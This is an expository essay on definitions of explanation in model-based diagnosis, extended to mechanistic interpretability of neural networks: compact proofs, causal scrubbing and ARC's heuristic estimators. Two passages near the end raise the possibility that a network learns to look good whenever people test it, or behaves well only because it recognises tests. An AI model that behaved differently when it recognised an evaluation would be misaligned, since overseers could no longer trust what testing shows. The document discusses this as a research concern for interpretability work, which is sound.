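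The description of a newly made device may cover only normal behavior. In the circuit of multipliers and adders, for example, no diagnosis implies A1's wrong output, because the description doesn't include what a faulty part produces. A program that had to cover abnormal values would therefore find no diagnosis whenever one was observed. OBS⁺ has to be empty here, which gives Reiter's method. Lucas warns, however, that the sentences in such a description differ in meaning from those in abductive diagnosis, since they connect normal states with normal findings instead of faults with symptoms. He finds that when researchers extend a theory to types of diagnosis it wasn't designed for, the results often lack conceptual clarity.

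The policy also doesn't help when a fault leaves the result looking normal, as with the two inverters whose errors cancel or the fake diamond on camera. With no abnormal observation to cover, nothing prompts the program to look further.

### Why inputs are context

Inputs don't belong in OBS⁺. Suppose the device from Poole's informal survey, which received a 4 at one port and showed a 16 at the other, is meant to square numbers. "The device works" implies that an input of 4 will produce a 16, but neither this nor any other statement about the device's state implies that anyone will enter a 4. If a diagnosis had to explain the 4, a working device would have no diagnosis. Poole notes an exception for programs that may assume inputs as hypotheses. Such a program could explain the 4 by assuming it, but that explanation would be useless.

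The 4 has to be part of the context, because predictions follow from the system description, the modes and the context. If the 4 were just an observation that the diagnosis had to be consistent with, a working device might output any square number, so "the device works" would no longer cover the 16.

Poole finds that consistency-based diagnosis needs the observation in the form "a 4 went in and a 16 came out", while abductive diagnosis needs "if a 4 goes in, a 16 comes out". Suppose a 4 went into a broken device and a 15 came out. If a consistency-based program has only the conditional "if a 4 goes in, a 15 comes out", its observation is still consistent with a working device, provided that nobody entered a 4. An abductive program can't derive "a 4 went in and a 15 came out" because it can't derive the 4. Poole's simplest solution is to give both programs the input as a fact. Console and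 Torasso do the same by separating the context from the observations.

The same value can be context for one question and an observation for another. If we ask why a heater is off, the thermostat setting is context, but if we ask why the setting is so low, it is an observation.

Measurement error also affects what a diagnosis has to imply. Suppose a voltmeter may be wrong by up to 0.05 volts and shows 0.02 for a shorted battery. The short implies a voltage of zero, but not the reading. In Poole's abductive program, the short can be combined with an assumed error of exactly 0.02 volts to imply the reading. In his consistency-based program, a rule that the true voltage lies within 0.05 volts of the reading is enough. The observation can also be recorded as a range, from −0.03 to 0.07 volts. The short then implies a voltage within that range without assuming a specific error.

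### Extensions of the range

Ten Teije and van Harmelen (1994) added more choices in *An extended spectrum of logical definitions for diagnostic systems*. They proposed a definition with six parameters and argued that it could describe many very different diagnostic systems. According to Lucas, their definition leaves open what "cover" and "consistent" mean, so a designer could replace strict logical implication with an approximate form. He adds that finding suitable replacements is far from trivial.

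Brusoni, Console and colleagues (1998), in *A spectrum of definitions for temporal model-based diagnosis*, extended the range to systems whose behavior depends on time. They found that defining an explanation then involves several choices, which they used to classify earlier methods and to suggest which one suits a given application. Time makes it harder to cover an observation. A leak that empties a tank in five to ten minutes implies that the tank will be empty after ten minutes, but not that it will run dry after exactly seven. It might be reasonable to require a diagnosis to explain why the tank is empty, but only to be consistent with when it ran dry.

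In 1998, Lucas took a different approach, comparing definitions of diagnosis by the hypotheses they accept. He began with what he called an evidence function, which lists the findings that may occur with each combination of faults or diseases. Combinations have their own entries because diseases can interact. For example, a lung infection causes fever and shortness of breath, but patients who also have Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder, usually have no fever. If the description contains the rule that a lung infection causes fever, ordinary logic can't express this exception, because adding an assumption never removes a conclusion.

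A notion of diagnosis, in Lucas's terms, is a rule that compares this list with the findings in a particular case. It then accepts a hypothesis, rejects it or adjusts it. He defines three such rules that never adjust:

- *strong-causality diagnosis* accepts a hypothesis if the listed findings are exactly the observed ones;
- *weak-causality diagnosis* accepts it if the list includes all the observed findings, even if it also includes others;
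- *consistency-based diagnosis* accepts it unless the list contains the opposite of an observed finding and not the finding itself.

In one of Lucas's examples, the list for influenza consists of fever and a sore throat. If a patient has both, all three rules accept influenza. If the patient has only a fever, strong-causality diagnosis rejects influenza because the sore throat is missing, and the other two accept it. If the patient has a fever and shortness of breath, only consistency-based diagnosis accepts it. Lucas proves that weak-causality diagnosis accepts every hypothesis that strong-causality diagnosis accepts, and that consistency-based diagnosis accepts every hypothesis that weak-causality diagnosis accepts.

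Weak-causality diagnosis counts a fever as accounted for if the disease *may* cause one, whereas covering requires the disease, with any further assumptions, to imply the fever. This difference matters for silent faults. Lucas sometimes represents an uncertain outcome by listing both possibilities, as he does for a circuit whose output may be 0 or 1 because the state of one gate is unknown. The list includes whichever output occurs, so the hypothesis passes the weak-causality rule without predicting which one would occur. If the list were empty, the same hypothesis would fail.

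Lucas also objects to rejecting a whole hypothesis when part of it is useful. Suppose a doctor suspects influenza together with an infection of the windpipe and bronchi, but the patient has only a sore throat. Strong-causality diagnosis rejects the whole hypothesis because there is no fever. One of Lucas's more flexible rules drops the influenza and keeps the infection, which accounts for the sore throat by itself. He argues that in many fields, particularly medicine, a diagnosis that leaves some findings unexplained is usually better than none. By that standard, the technicians with a low *p* and a high *q* would be better off with A and B as partial explanations than with an empty list.

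## When do the two methods give the same answer?

The choice of OBS⁺ matters only when some candidate is consistent with an observation without covering it. Theseider Dupré calls a system description fully predictive if, for any context and any assignment of modes, it gives exactly one value for every observable quantity. With such a description, every candidate consistent with an observation also covers it, so consistency-based diagnosis, abductive diagnosis and everything between them return the same answers.

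The proof is short. Take any assignment of modes and any observed quantity. The description is fully predictive, so S contains a single value, *v*. If the assignment is consistent with the observation, S and O overlap, and the only value they can share is *v*. But then *v* lies in O, and since S contains nothing else, all of S lies in O. In symbols, for S = {v},

S ∩ O ≠ ∅ ⟺ v ∈ O ⟺ S ⊆ O.

Consistency also has to hold for all the observations together. With a fully predictive description, checking each observation separately is enough, because the description allows only one combination of values, and if each value fits its observation, the combination fits them all.

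*Abduction as belief revision* (Boutilier and Becher, 1995) uses the example of a lamp to show how a description can become fully predictive. The lamp consists of a plug and a bulb, and it may be bright, dim or dark. The first description contains one rule, that the lamp is bright if both parts work. The second adds that it is dark if both are broken, and the third also adds that it is dim if exactly one is broken. The table gives S for each combination of faults.

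| Broken parts | First description | Second description | Third description |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | bright | bright | bright |
| bulb | any | any | dim |
| plug | any | any | dim |
| both | any | dark | dark |

Suppose the lamp is dim. Under the first description, a broken bulb, a broken plug and two broken parts are all consistent with the dimness, but none of them implies it. Under the second, two broken parts are no longer consistent with it, but neither a broken bulb nor a broken plug implies it. Under the third, a broken bulb and a broken plug each imply it, and no other candidate is consistent with it.

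Whether a description is fully predictive also depends on how finely people observe. Suppose the only rule about faults is that a lamp with any broken part is dim or dark. This rule doesn't predict which, so no fault covers "dim". But if users can report only "bright" or "not bright", they report both dim and dark lamps as "not bright". Every combination of faults then predicts exactly one report, and the proof works for reports as it did for single values.

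Few descriptions are fully predictive for quantities that vary continuously, as Theseider Dupré concedes. Full prediction is more realistic for digital circuits, or for descriptions that record only whether a quantity is high or low. De Kleer and Williams's unknown mode also conflicts with full prediction, because it allows every value by design. A program that leaves room for unforeseen faults therefore can't have a fully predictive description of anything those faults might affect.

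The two methods can agree and still both be wrong. Suppose the mains voltage drops, so that a lamp with a working plug and a working bulb becomes dim. Using the third description, both methods conclude that exactly one part is broken. The description gives a definite prediction for every combination of faults it contains, which Theseider Dupré calls forward completeness, but it isn't backward complete because it omits low mains voltage as a cause of a dim lamp. Poole's description of batteries may be backward complete but not forward complete. Even if "normal", "flat" and "shorted" were the only possible modes, only "shorted" would give an exact voltage.

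### Closing the list of causes

The two methods can also come to agree through closure, which means adding statements that the known causes are the only ones. "Every battery is normal, flat or shorted" is a statement of this kind. Teusink (1996), in *Three-valued completion for abductive logic programs*, illustrates the general procedure with four statements about birds:

- a bird flies if it is not abnormal;
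- a penguin is abnormal;
- an ostrich is abnormal;
- Tweety is a bird.

Closure turns each "if" into "if and only if". The things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't abnormal, and the abnormal things are exactly the penguins and ostriches. Suppose Tweety is a bird and we observe that Tweety doesn't fly. We can then deduce that Tweety is abnormal, and therefore a penguin or an ostrich. An abductive program would reach the same result by returning "penguin" and "ostrich" as separate explanations.

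Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso (1991), in *On the Relationship between Abduction and Deduction*, proposed this way of recovering abductive answers and proved that it works for a wide class of descriptions. Write SD* for the closed description, φ for the observation and δ for a statement about the possible causes. Abduction looks for a δ such that

SD* ∪ {δ} ⊨ φ,

while the deductive version looks for the most specific δ such that

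SD* ∪ {φ} ⊨ δ.

The observation and the explanation have changed places. Abduction may have many answers, but deduction has only one, which combines the alternatives with "or".

The result depends on several conditions. One is that closure must not extend to the hypotheses. No rule states what makes something a penguin, so closing "penguin" would imply that there are no penguins, leaving nothing to assume. Another is that the rules must not be circular. Teusink reports that Console and colleagues considered it useless to explain a fact in terms of itself. Circular rules can also make the closed description contradictory. For example, "p if not p" would become "p if and only if not p". Teusink wanted to allow some programs that this condition excludes, so he used a logic in which a statement can be true, false or undetermined.

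The most demanding condition is that the list of causes must be complete. Konolige (1992), in *Abduction Vs. Closure In Causal Theories*, compared abduction with a deductive method that adds closure and assumes as little causation as possible. He found the deductive method strictly stronger, but it requires full knowledge of what causes what in the domain, an assumption that closure makes explicit.

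For simple rules like those about Tweety, closure makes the two methods agree by supplying missing predictions. Before closure, a Tweety that was neither a penguin nor an ostrich might still have been abnormal for some other reason, so the rules didn't imply that it flies until closure was added. With closure, deciding which hypotheses are true also determines whether every other statement is true or false, so the description is fully predictive. According to Theseider Dupré, the earlier results by Konolige and by Poole (1994) covered only true-or-false predictions, whereas his own proof allows any set of values.

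Closure can also give an answer where abduction gives none. Suppose a battery can only be normal, shorted or flat, and it reads 0.8 volts. That is too low for a normal battery and too high for a shorted one, so the battery must be flat. But "flat" doesn't imply a reading of 0.8 volts, so an abductive program whose only hypothesis about flat batteries is "flat" finds no explanation for the reading.

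### When a description predicts only a range

Theseider Dupré assumes that devices themselves behave deterministically, at least above the quantum scale and while their components stay in the same modes. In his view, abstraction makes predictions imprecise. The word "flat", for example, covers many states of a battery, so nobody has to work out its exact voltage. Engineers sometimes use such abstractions because they don't know the details and sometimes because it is convenient. Boutilier and Becher mention a weak battery that makes an electronic display show strange readings. People may know that this happens without being able to predict which reading will appear.

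Henry Kautz found the same problem in plan recognition, where a program tries to infer people's plans from their actions. Theseider Dupré retells Kautz's example of someone who goes to a certain supermarket. The plan of getting food implies going to some supermarket, but not to that particular one. Kautz therefore rejected explicit abduction and used closure. If a program has a list of every plan that involves going to a supermarket, it can infer that the person has one of those plans, whichever supermarket the person chose. The list again has to be complete. If getting food is the only plan on it, the program will infer that someone who goes to the supermarket to meet a friend is getting food.

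Poole keeps abduction and lets the hypothesis name the value, as he did for the normal battery. The hypothesis "flat and producing 0.8 volts" then implies a reading of 0.8 volts. A single rule still describes all flat batteries, but the program can reason about a specific one when it needs to. Poole offers this in reply to Drew McDermott, who claimed in 1987 that abductive reasoning had fatal flaws. Poole thinks McDermott encountered these problems only because he didn't allow hypotheses that name a value.

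However, a program that may assume any exact value in a range can cover a reading simply by assuming it. Let *v* be an exact reading. If *v* lies in the range for flat batteries, the program can assume "flat and producing *v* volts", which covers the reading. If *v* lies outside the range, that hypothesis contradicts the description. So the program accepts a flat battery as the explanation of exactly those readings that are consistent with one. The two methods agree again, but only because covering a reading now requires no more than being consistent with it.

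Only the range can now exclude wrong diagnoses, and a wide range excludes very few. In one version of Poole's example, the only fault hypothesis is that a battery is broken and produces some voltage outside the normal range. Two such batteries in series read 1.456 volts. One diagnosis he derives is that both are broken, and its conditions would allow one battery to produce 100 volts and the other −98.544, which together imply the exact reading. If the unknown mode could also be assumed to produce a specific value, it would account for every possible reading.

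A program that ranks diagnoses by probability ranks a hypothesis the same whether or not it names the observed value. Suppose a battery is flat with probability *p*, and a flat battery has *n* equally likely voltages. The hypothesis "flat" has prior probability *p*, and the observed voltage *v* has probability 1/*n* under it. The hypothesis "flat and producing *v* volts" has prior probability *p*/*n*, and the observed voltage has probability 1 under it. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observation gives *p*/*n* in both cases.

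A named value is more useful when it has consequences for another measurement. If b1 reads 0.8 volts by itself and the pair reads 2.2 volts, assuming that b1 is flat and producing 0.8 volts implies that b2 is producing 1.4 volts. The only listed mode that allows this is "normal".

Jerry Hobbs and colleagues proposed an extra assumption that stands for the missing detail without naming it. In the example that Theseider Dupré takes from them, a program has to explain why something is lube oil, but its assumptions imply only that it is a fluid. They replace the rule that all lube oil is fluid with

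fluid(x) ∧ etc(x) ↔ lube_oil(x),

where "etc" stands for whatever else makes a fluid lube oil, and the program is free to assume it. It resembles the unnamed condition under which influenza causes muscle pain. It is even cheaper than a named voltage, because no range limits it, although it does mark the point where the explanation is incomplete.

Marie-Odile Cordier objected to named values in 1998 because they can multiply the number of hypotheses. She instead let a prediction explain an observation by being a more abstract version of it, so "between 0.3 and 1.2 volts" explains "0.8 volts". In terms of sets, O lies inside S, which is the reverse of covering. She also defined a conditional explanation, which requires only that something be more specific than both the prediction and the observation. For instance, "A or B" conditionally explains "A or C" because A is more specific than both.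 Theseider Dupré points out that this is just consistency, since it requires only that S and O overlap. For an exact reading, O has one member, so Cordier's two definitions are equivalent and both accept whatever is consistent.

### The tank and its control system

For exact readings, Poole's and Cordier's repairs allow the same faults as consistency-based diagnosis. Theseider Dupré still prefers to adapt abduction because it can give the same correct diagnoses with, in his view, a better notion of explanation, "at least for someone". His example of the tank with a failing pump supports this view well.

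For each quantity *x* in this example, the deviation is Δx = x − x_ref, where x_ref is the expected value, and the description keeps only the sign of the deviation, written [Δx]. One equation relates the liquid in the tank to the flows in and out:

∂Δlevel = [Δin] ⊖ [Δout]

Here ⊖ subtracts one sign from another, and ∂Δlevel is the direction in which the level's deviation is changing. If the inflow is too low and the outflow is as expected, the level starts to deviate downward. The same statement applies whether the level falls when it should be constant, falls too fast, or rises too slowly. Engineers can therefore describe many situations at once without knowing the exact flows.

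The equation is less useful once the control system has reduced the outflow, because both deviations are negative and their difference can have any sign. The pump fault therefore covers none of the level's later trends.

Suppose the level now starts to return to its expected value. Theseider Dupré looks for the weakest assumption that implies this when combined with the pump fault. He finds that it is

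|Δout| > |Δin|,

which means that the outflow has dropped by more than the inflow has. In ordinary language, the control system is compensating for the fault.

A similar assumption covers each of the other outcomes. If the two drops are equal, the level's deviation stays constant, and if the outflow has dropped by less, the deviation continues to grow. The program can therefore cover any trend, just as Poole's program can cover any voltage in a range. But the assumption about the flows adds information to the observation. An engineer could check it with flow meters, without looking at the level, and would learn from it that the control system is working. "Flat and producing 0.8 volts" includes the same voltage that the meter showed, so there may be nothing further to check.

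In Boutilier and Becher's theory, every observation explains itself, and no other statement gives a stronger reason to believe it. They rely on practical considerations, such as how informative an answer is, rather than a logical rule to exclude such explanations. Sometimes repeating the observation is the best answer available. Someone who asks why the grass is wet may learn that it rained, but if they then ask why it rained, they may only be told again that it rained.

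### Explanations that allow exceptions

The wet grass example also shows why requiring an explanation to imply the observation may be too strict. A sprinkler that was on explains the wet grass well but doesn't imply it, since a tarpaulin may have covered the grass or the water main may have broken. We could add that nothing interfered, but nobody can list everything that might. Boutilier and Becher therefore require only that an explanation make the observation expected.

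They rank possible situations by how plausible they are. To test an explanation, they consider the situations in which it is true and keep only the most plausible ones. Let S′ be the set of values that the observed quantity takes in those. In the notation used so far, their two main kinds of explanation are then:

- a **predictive explanation**, for which S′ lies inside O, so that anyone who came to believe the explanation would expect the observation;
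- a **might explanation**, for which S′ and O overlap, so that this person would at least consider the observation possible.

These are covering and consistency again, with S′ in place of S. (Boutilier and Becher add some conditions on what the person believed beforehand.)

Because S′ leaves out the less plausible situations, a might explanation has to do more than avoid contradicting the observation. In one of their examples, Fred can shop at a nearby supermarket, A, or at two more distant ones, B and C. We expect him to go to A, but he goes to C. If Fred dislikes the service at A, we would expect him to go to B or C, so his dislike is a might explanation of his choice, though not a predictive one. The fact that Fred's office door is open doesn't contradict his going to C either, but it is not even a might explanation, because in the most plausible situations with an open door he still goes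 to A.

Boutilier and Becher reconstruct both methods in this way. For consistency-based diagnosis, they count one situation as more plausible than another if its broken components are only some of those broken in the other. They prove that the consistency-based diagnoses correspond exactly to the might explanations that consist of broken components, and that the most plausible of these are Reiter's minimal diagnoses. A diagnosis needs to name only the broken components, since the others work in the most plausible situations. If we keep the description and ordering but require predictive explanations, we get diagnoses that imply the observation, as in abductive diagnosis. Few such diagnoses exist unless the description includes the effects of faults.

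Poole's system Theorist also works with general rules that have exceptions, and this can make its explanations weaker than they look. Boutilier and Becher consider three such rules: university students are adults, adults are employed, and university students are not employed. Theorist may use whichever of these rules it needs, provided they don't contradict the facts. Being a student then explains why someone has a job, because students are adults and adults are employed, but it equally explains why someone doesn't have one. Boutilier and Becher suggest requiring the observation to follow from every maximal set of rules that can be used together, which neither explanation satisfies. Gerhard Brewka's extension of Theorist can instead give the rule that students are not employed priority over the rule that adults are, so that being a student predicts having no job.

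An expectation can also disappear when we learn something new. Rain explains wet grass because nothing covers the grass in the most plausible situations with rain. If we add that the grass was covered, it is dry in the most plausible situations that remain, so S′ changes from "wet" to "dry". This can't happen with strict implication, because a further assumption can remove values from S but can't add any.

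Which fact counts as the explanation depends on what is usual. If it rains most days and the grass is normally covered, the natural explanation for wet grass is that someone took the cover off, and the rain is a background condition.

If S′ contains a single value, Theseider Dupré's proof applies to it just as it did to S, so every might explanation of this kind is also predictive. But this holds only until new information changes S′. Suppose a gardener attributes the wet grass to last night's rain and then learns that a tarpaulin covered the grass all night. If the rules about rain and covers allow exceptions, rain never strictly implied wet grass, and it is still strictly consistent with it. Learning about the tarpaulin changes only what the gardener should have expected, from wet grass to dry, so the rain no longer explains why the grass is wet.

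## What counts as explaining a neural network's behavior?

A neural network's weights fully predict its behavior, because together with an input they determine the output. But listing the weights explains very little. A useful explanation has to leave most of them out, so it will seldom imply the exact output. Researchers differ on how much about the output it should still imply.

### Proofs about accuracy

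The strictest standard is proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

Gross and colleagues worked out from the weights how the networks find the largest number. A transformer gives each item in its input some amount of attention. In these networks, a number n gets about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies whichever number gets the most attention. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

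They then used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them, and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter proof replaces each input with a few simpler ones, which contain its largest number, its last number and at most one other. The network's structure guarantees that if the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. Still shorter proofs approximate parts of the network and bound the error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

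| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| simpler inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| approximations | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| approximations with cruder error bounds | about 2²¹ | as low as 0.0003% |

The proof from simpler inputs reduces the work by a factor of four million and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the work by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 percentage points.

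With a proven lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy, S is the range from 95.3% to 100%. The proof therefore covers the observation that the network is right at least nine times in ten, but not the measured accuracy of 99.92%. The bound is lower than the measured accuracy because the proof counts an input as correct only if it establishes that the network gets it right. It doesn't establish this for about one input in twenty, although the network gets nearly all of those right too. A proof that the accuracy is at least zero would hold for any network and, like the unknown mode, would rule nothing out.

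The shorter proofs give much looser bounds because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Where the explanation leaves out part of the network, the proof must assume the values that would hurt the network's performance most. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. The worst possible combination of the small approximation errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up in practice.

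Even among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose weights fitted the simple account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity.

Research on classifiers uses the term "abductive explanation" differently, to mean a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are. Suppose one of these networks never makes a mistake. If its input is 63, 5, 20 and 8, the 63 is an abductive explanation by itself, because no number can exceed it. If the input is 20, 5, 13 and 8, the explanation needs all four numbers, since changing any one of them could change the answer. These features imply the output only by way of the whole network. The explanation consists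 entirely of inputs, which are treated as context in a diagnosis, and doesn't involve attention or copying.

### Replacing what shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) relies on experiments instead of proofs. A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. A hypothesis about how the network works implies which activations can be replaced with values from other inputs without affecting its behavior. In causal scrubbing, researchers make those replacements and measure how much of the performance survives. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wanted a number for how well an interpretation explains a behavior. One such number is the share of the loss recovered, where the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. It is 100% if the network does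 as well with the replacements as without them.

Gross and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind on their networks. They set the part of the attention that depends on position to zero, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This supports their claim that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

They describe a proof as a similar operation that substitutes the most harmful values. The contrast resembles the one between S and Boutilier and Becher's S′. A proof has to cover everything the unexplained parts might do, while scrubbing covers what they do on ordinary inputs. A hypothesis may therefore pass scrubbing even though some rare combination of activations would ruin the network's performance.

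A hypothesis can also pass too easily. The hypothesis that every activation matters allows no replacements, so it recovers all of the loss. This amounts to answering "these are the weights" again, and a score based only on performance can't penalize it.

### Estimating from arguments

ARC wants explanations that predict a network's behavior without amounting to a proof. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu defined a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a quantity from the arguments it receives. Let Y be a mathematical expression, such as a network's average loss, and let Π be a set of arguments. The estimate is written

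G(Y | Π).

Like a proof checker, G doesn't generate arguments, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments people give it. If an argument proves that Y lies between two bounds, the estimate must also lie between them. G treats two parts of Y as independent unless an argument includes a relationship between them.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this with the sum of twenty digits,

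Y = d₆(√101) + d₆(√102) + … + d₆(√120),

where d₆ stands for the sixth digit after the decimal point. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate for each is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 90. G then receives proofs of the digits one at a time. The first four are 5, 4, 1 and 9. A proof of one digit changes nothing about the others. The table compares the estimates with the range of values that the proofs allow.

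| Digits proved | Values the proofs allow | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 180 | 90 |
| 1 | 5 to 176 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 9 to 171 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 to 163 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 19 to 163 | 91 |
| all 20 | 78 | 78 |

The range always contains the right answer and narrows with every proof, but for a long time it is too wide to be very useful. The estimate is usable from the start but can get worse as proofs are added. After four proofs it is 91, further from the right answer of 78 than it was at the beginning.

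Arguments can also be weaker than these. One might show only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, so its sixth decimal digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. The estimate would then be 6.5 for that digit and 92 for the sum.

An estimate of 90.5 can't be exactly right, because the sum is a whole number. G therefore doesn't provide a single-member S, which would have made consistency and covering equivalent. Anyone who uses G to judge an explanation still has to decide how close the estimate must be to the sum.

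The estimator also differs from someone who samples. The first four digits average 4.75, so a person who treated them as typical would estimate 95 for all twenty. G still uses 4.5 for each remaining digit and estimates 91. ARC calls this kind of estimate mechanistic, though it has no exact definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, gives the rule that one should never assume unseen behavior resembles behavior people have seen. The reason is that a network may have learned to look good whenever people test it, in which case a sample of its behavior will look good too.

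### What an empty explanation predicts

Without any arguments about a network's structure, G should estimate the loss as if the weights were random, as they are before training, which gives a high loss. In an example from ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a network has to choose among ten numbers, and its estimated accuracy before any analysis might be 10%. Arguments about the structure explain the network's success to the extent that they lower the estimated loss. ARC hopes to apply the same arguments to individual new inputs.

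An empty explanation does much worse here than in consistency-based diagnosis. The unknown mode never conflicts with a reading, whereas G with no arguments predicts that the network will perform badly, so good performance still needs an explanation. The prediction comes from the choice of default, not from logic, since a network that nobody has analyzed may be accurate.

A default doesn't protect G from one-sided arguments. Suppose someone gives it correct proofs for the sixth digits of √104, √110, √114 and √116 and for no others. These digits are 9, 8, 8 and 9, so the estimate rises to 34 + 16 × 4.5 = 106, much further from the truth than the original 90. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* leaves open whether G should detect that the arguments were selected, or whether a separate measure should mark them as poor.

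A more basic difficulty is that nobody has found a satisfactory G. The paper proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For instance, before G receives the proof about √101, it should estimate that its later estimate will be 90, because its current estimate should already include any increase it expects. But an estimator could meet this requirement by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, without getting better at estimating anything else.

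The paper therefore also considers a requirement that G's errors average out over a known collection of problems. In one simple case, involving products of random variables, the obvious way to combine estimates to meet such a requirement is probably too hard to compute. In another case, the combined estimate of a nonnegative quantity could be negative. The choice of problems was also arbitrary, and the paper ends without a rule that its authors find adequate.

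### Charging for the explanation

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that parts of a network don't interact in some harmful way. With a heuristic explanation, we assume there is no such interaction until someone points one out. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for a network that finds the largest of several numbers, and the resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

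The post also proposes a way to compare explanations, called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a coin that lands heads carries one. Then

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An explanation increases the first term whenever it relies on a check that happened to succeed, and reduces the second by making the behavior more likely.

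ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Each input feeds into both halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
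| also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The pattern of NOT gates makes the final gate's two inputs tend to be opposites, which raises the probability to about 0.78. This saves 15 bits but also uses 15, so it hardly helps until someone notices the matching ANDs and ORs. Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE and the explanation is now a proof.

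How well the OR gate explains the circuit's behavior depends on which behavior we mean. The gate makes TRUE the expected output for any single input, with a probability of 3/4. But at those odds, the circuit would output TRUE on all 256 inputs only about once in 2¹⁰⁶ attempts, so the gate leaves the fact that it does so almost entirely unexplained.

Surprise accounting also deals with explanations that merely repeat the behavior. A list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing to explain, but the list itself would take 256 bits, which is no better than having no explanation. Naming a battery's exact voltage brought no gain in probability either. ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation when no other explanation has a lower total, as may happen when a network has memorized facts. The method wouldn't stop G from believing a one-sided set of proofs, though it should help people search for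 better arguments.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* suggests a more concrete form for such explanations, called activation modeling, in which the explanation is a statistical description of the network's activations, layer by layer. One could fit a normal distribution to each layer, for example, and use it to answer questions about the output. Normal distributions are too simple to explain everything networks do, so the method needs a richer class of descriptions. It also needs a measure that favors descriptions that account for the behavior in question and in which each layer fits the next. Neither existed in 2024. With both, a search like the one that trains the network could look for a good description automatically.

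### The search in late 2026

ARC has since adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The conjecture behind it, the matching sampling principle, is that for any amount of computation, a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs.

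The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. For one standard type, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and computes statistics such as averages and correlations layer by layer. ARC has also started a public contest to improve on such algorithms.

Trained networks are much harder to explain, even when they are tiny. In *AlgZoo*, ARC defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, and applies this standard to networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with 10 parameters, which takes lists of two numbers, is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Analyzing its weights gives almost exactly that error rate, with a total surprise of about 40 bits. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed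 about as many bits to select those weights. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

A network with 432 parameters that takes a list of ten numbers as input still has no explanation that meets ARC's standard. The researchers found out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last. They also used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. Although many people would call this an explanation, ARC doesn't, because the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

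Results for rare outputs are also mixed. *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, covers how to estimate the chance of an output too rare to appear in a sample. In experiments with small language models, methods that examined activations did better than plain sampling but worse than the best alternatives.

A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and an estimator needs advice about that structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, still the newest post on ARC's blog in mid-November 2026, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to supply this advice. Nobody has turned the hope of detecting mechanistic anomalies into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set that work aside for now.

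Christiano is more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the research as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior in the first place, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

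David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, considers those goals practically hopeless. He worries mainly that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, which an analysis of its weights can't include. Researchers have to accept the pairing as a bare fact about the training data. But if they may accept any regularity this way, they could also accept that a network behaves well in tests, without learning whether it does so only because it recognizes the tests.

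An explanation can also explain too much. A network may store the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. A search that rewards deeper explanations could then waste effort rediscovering gravity to link them.

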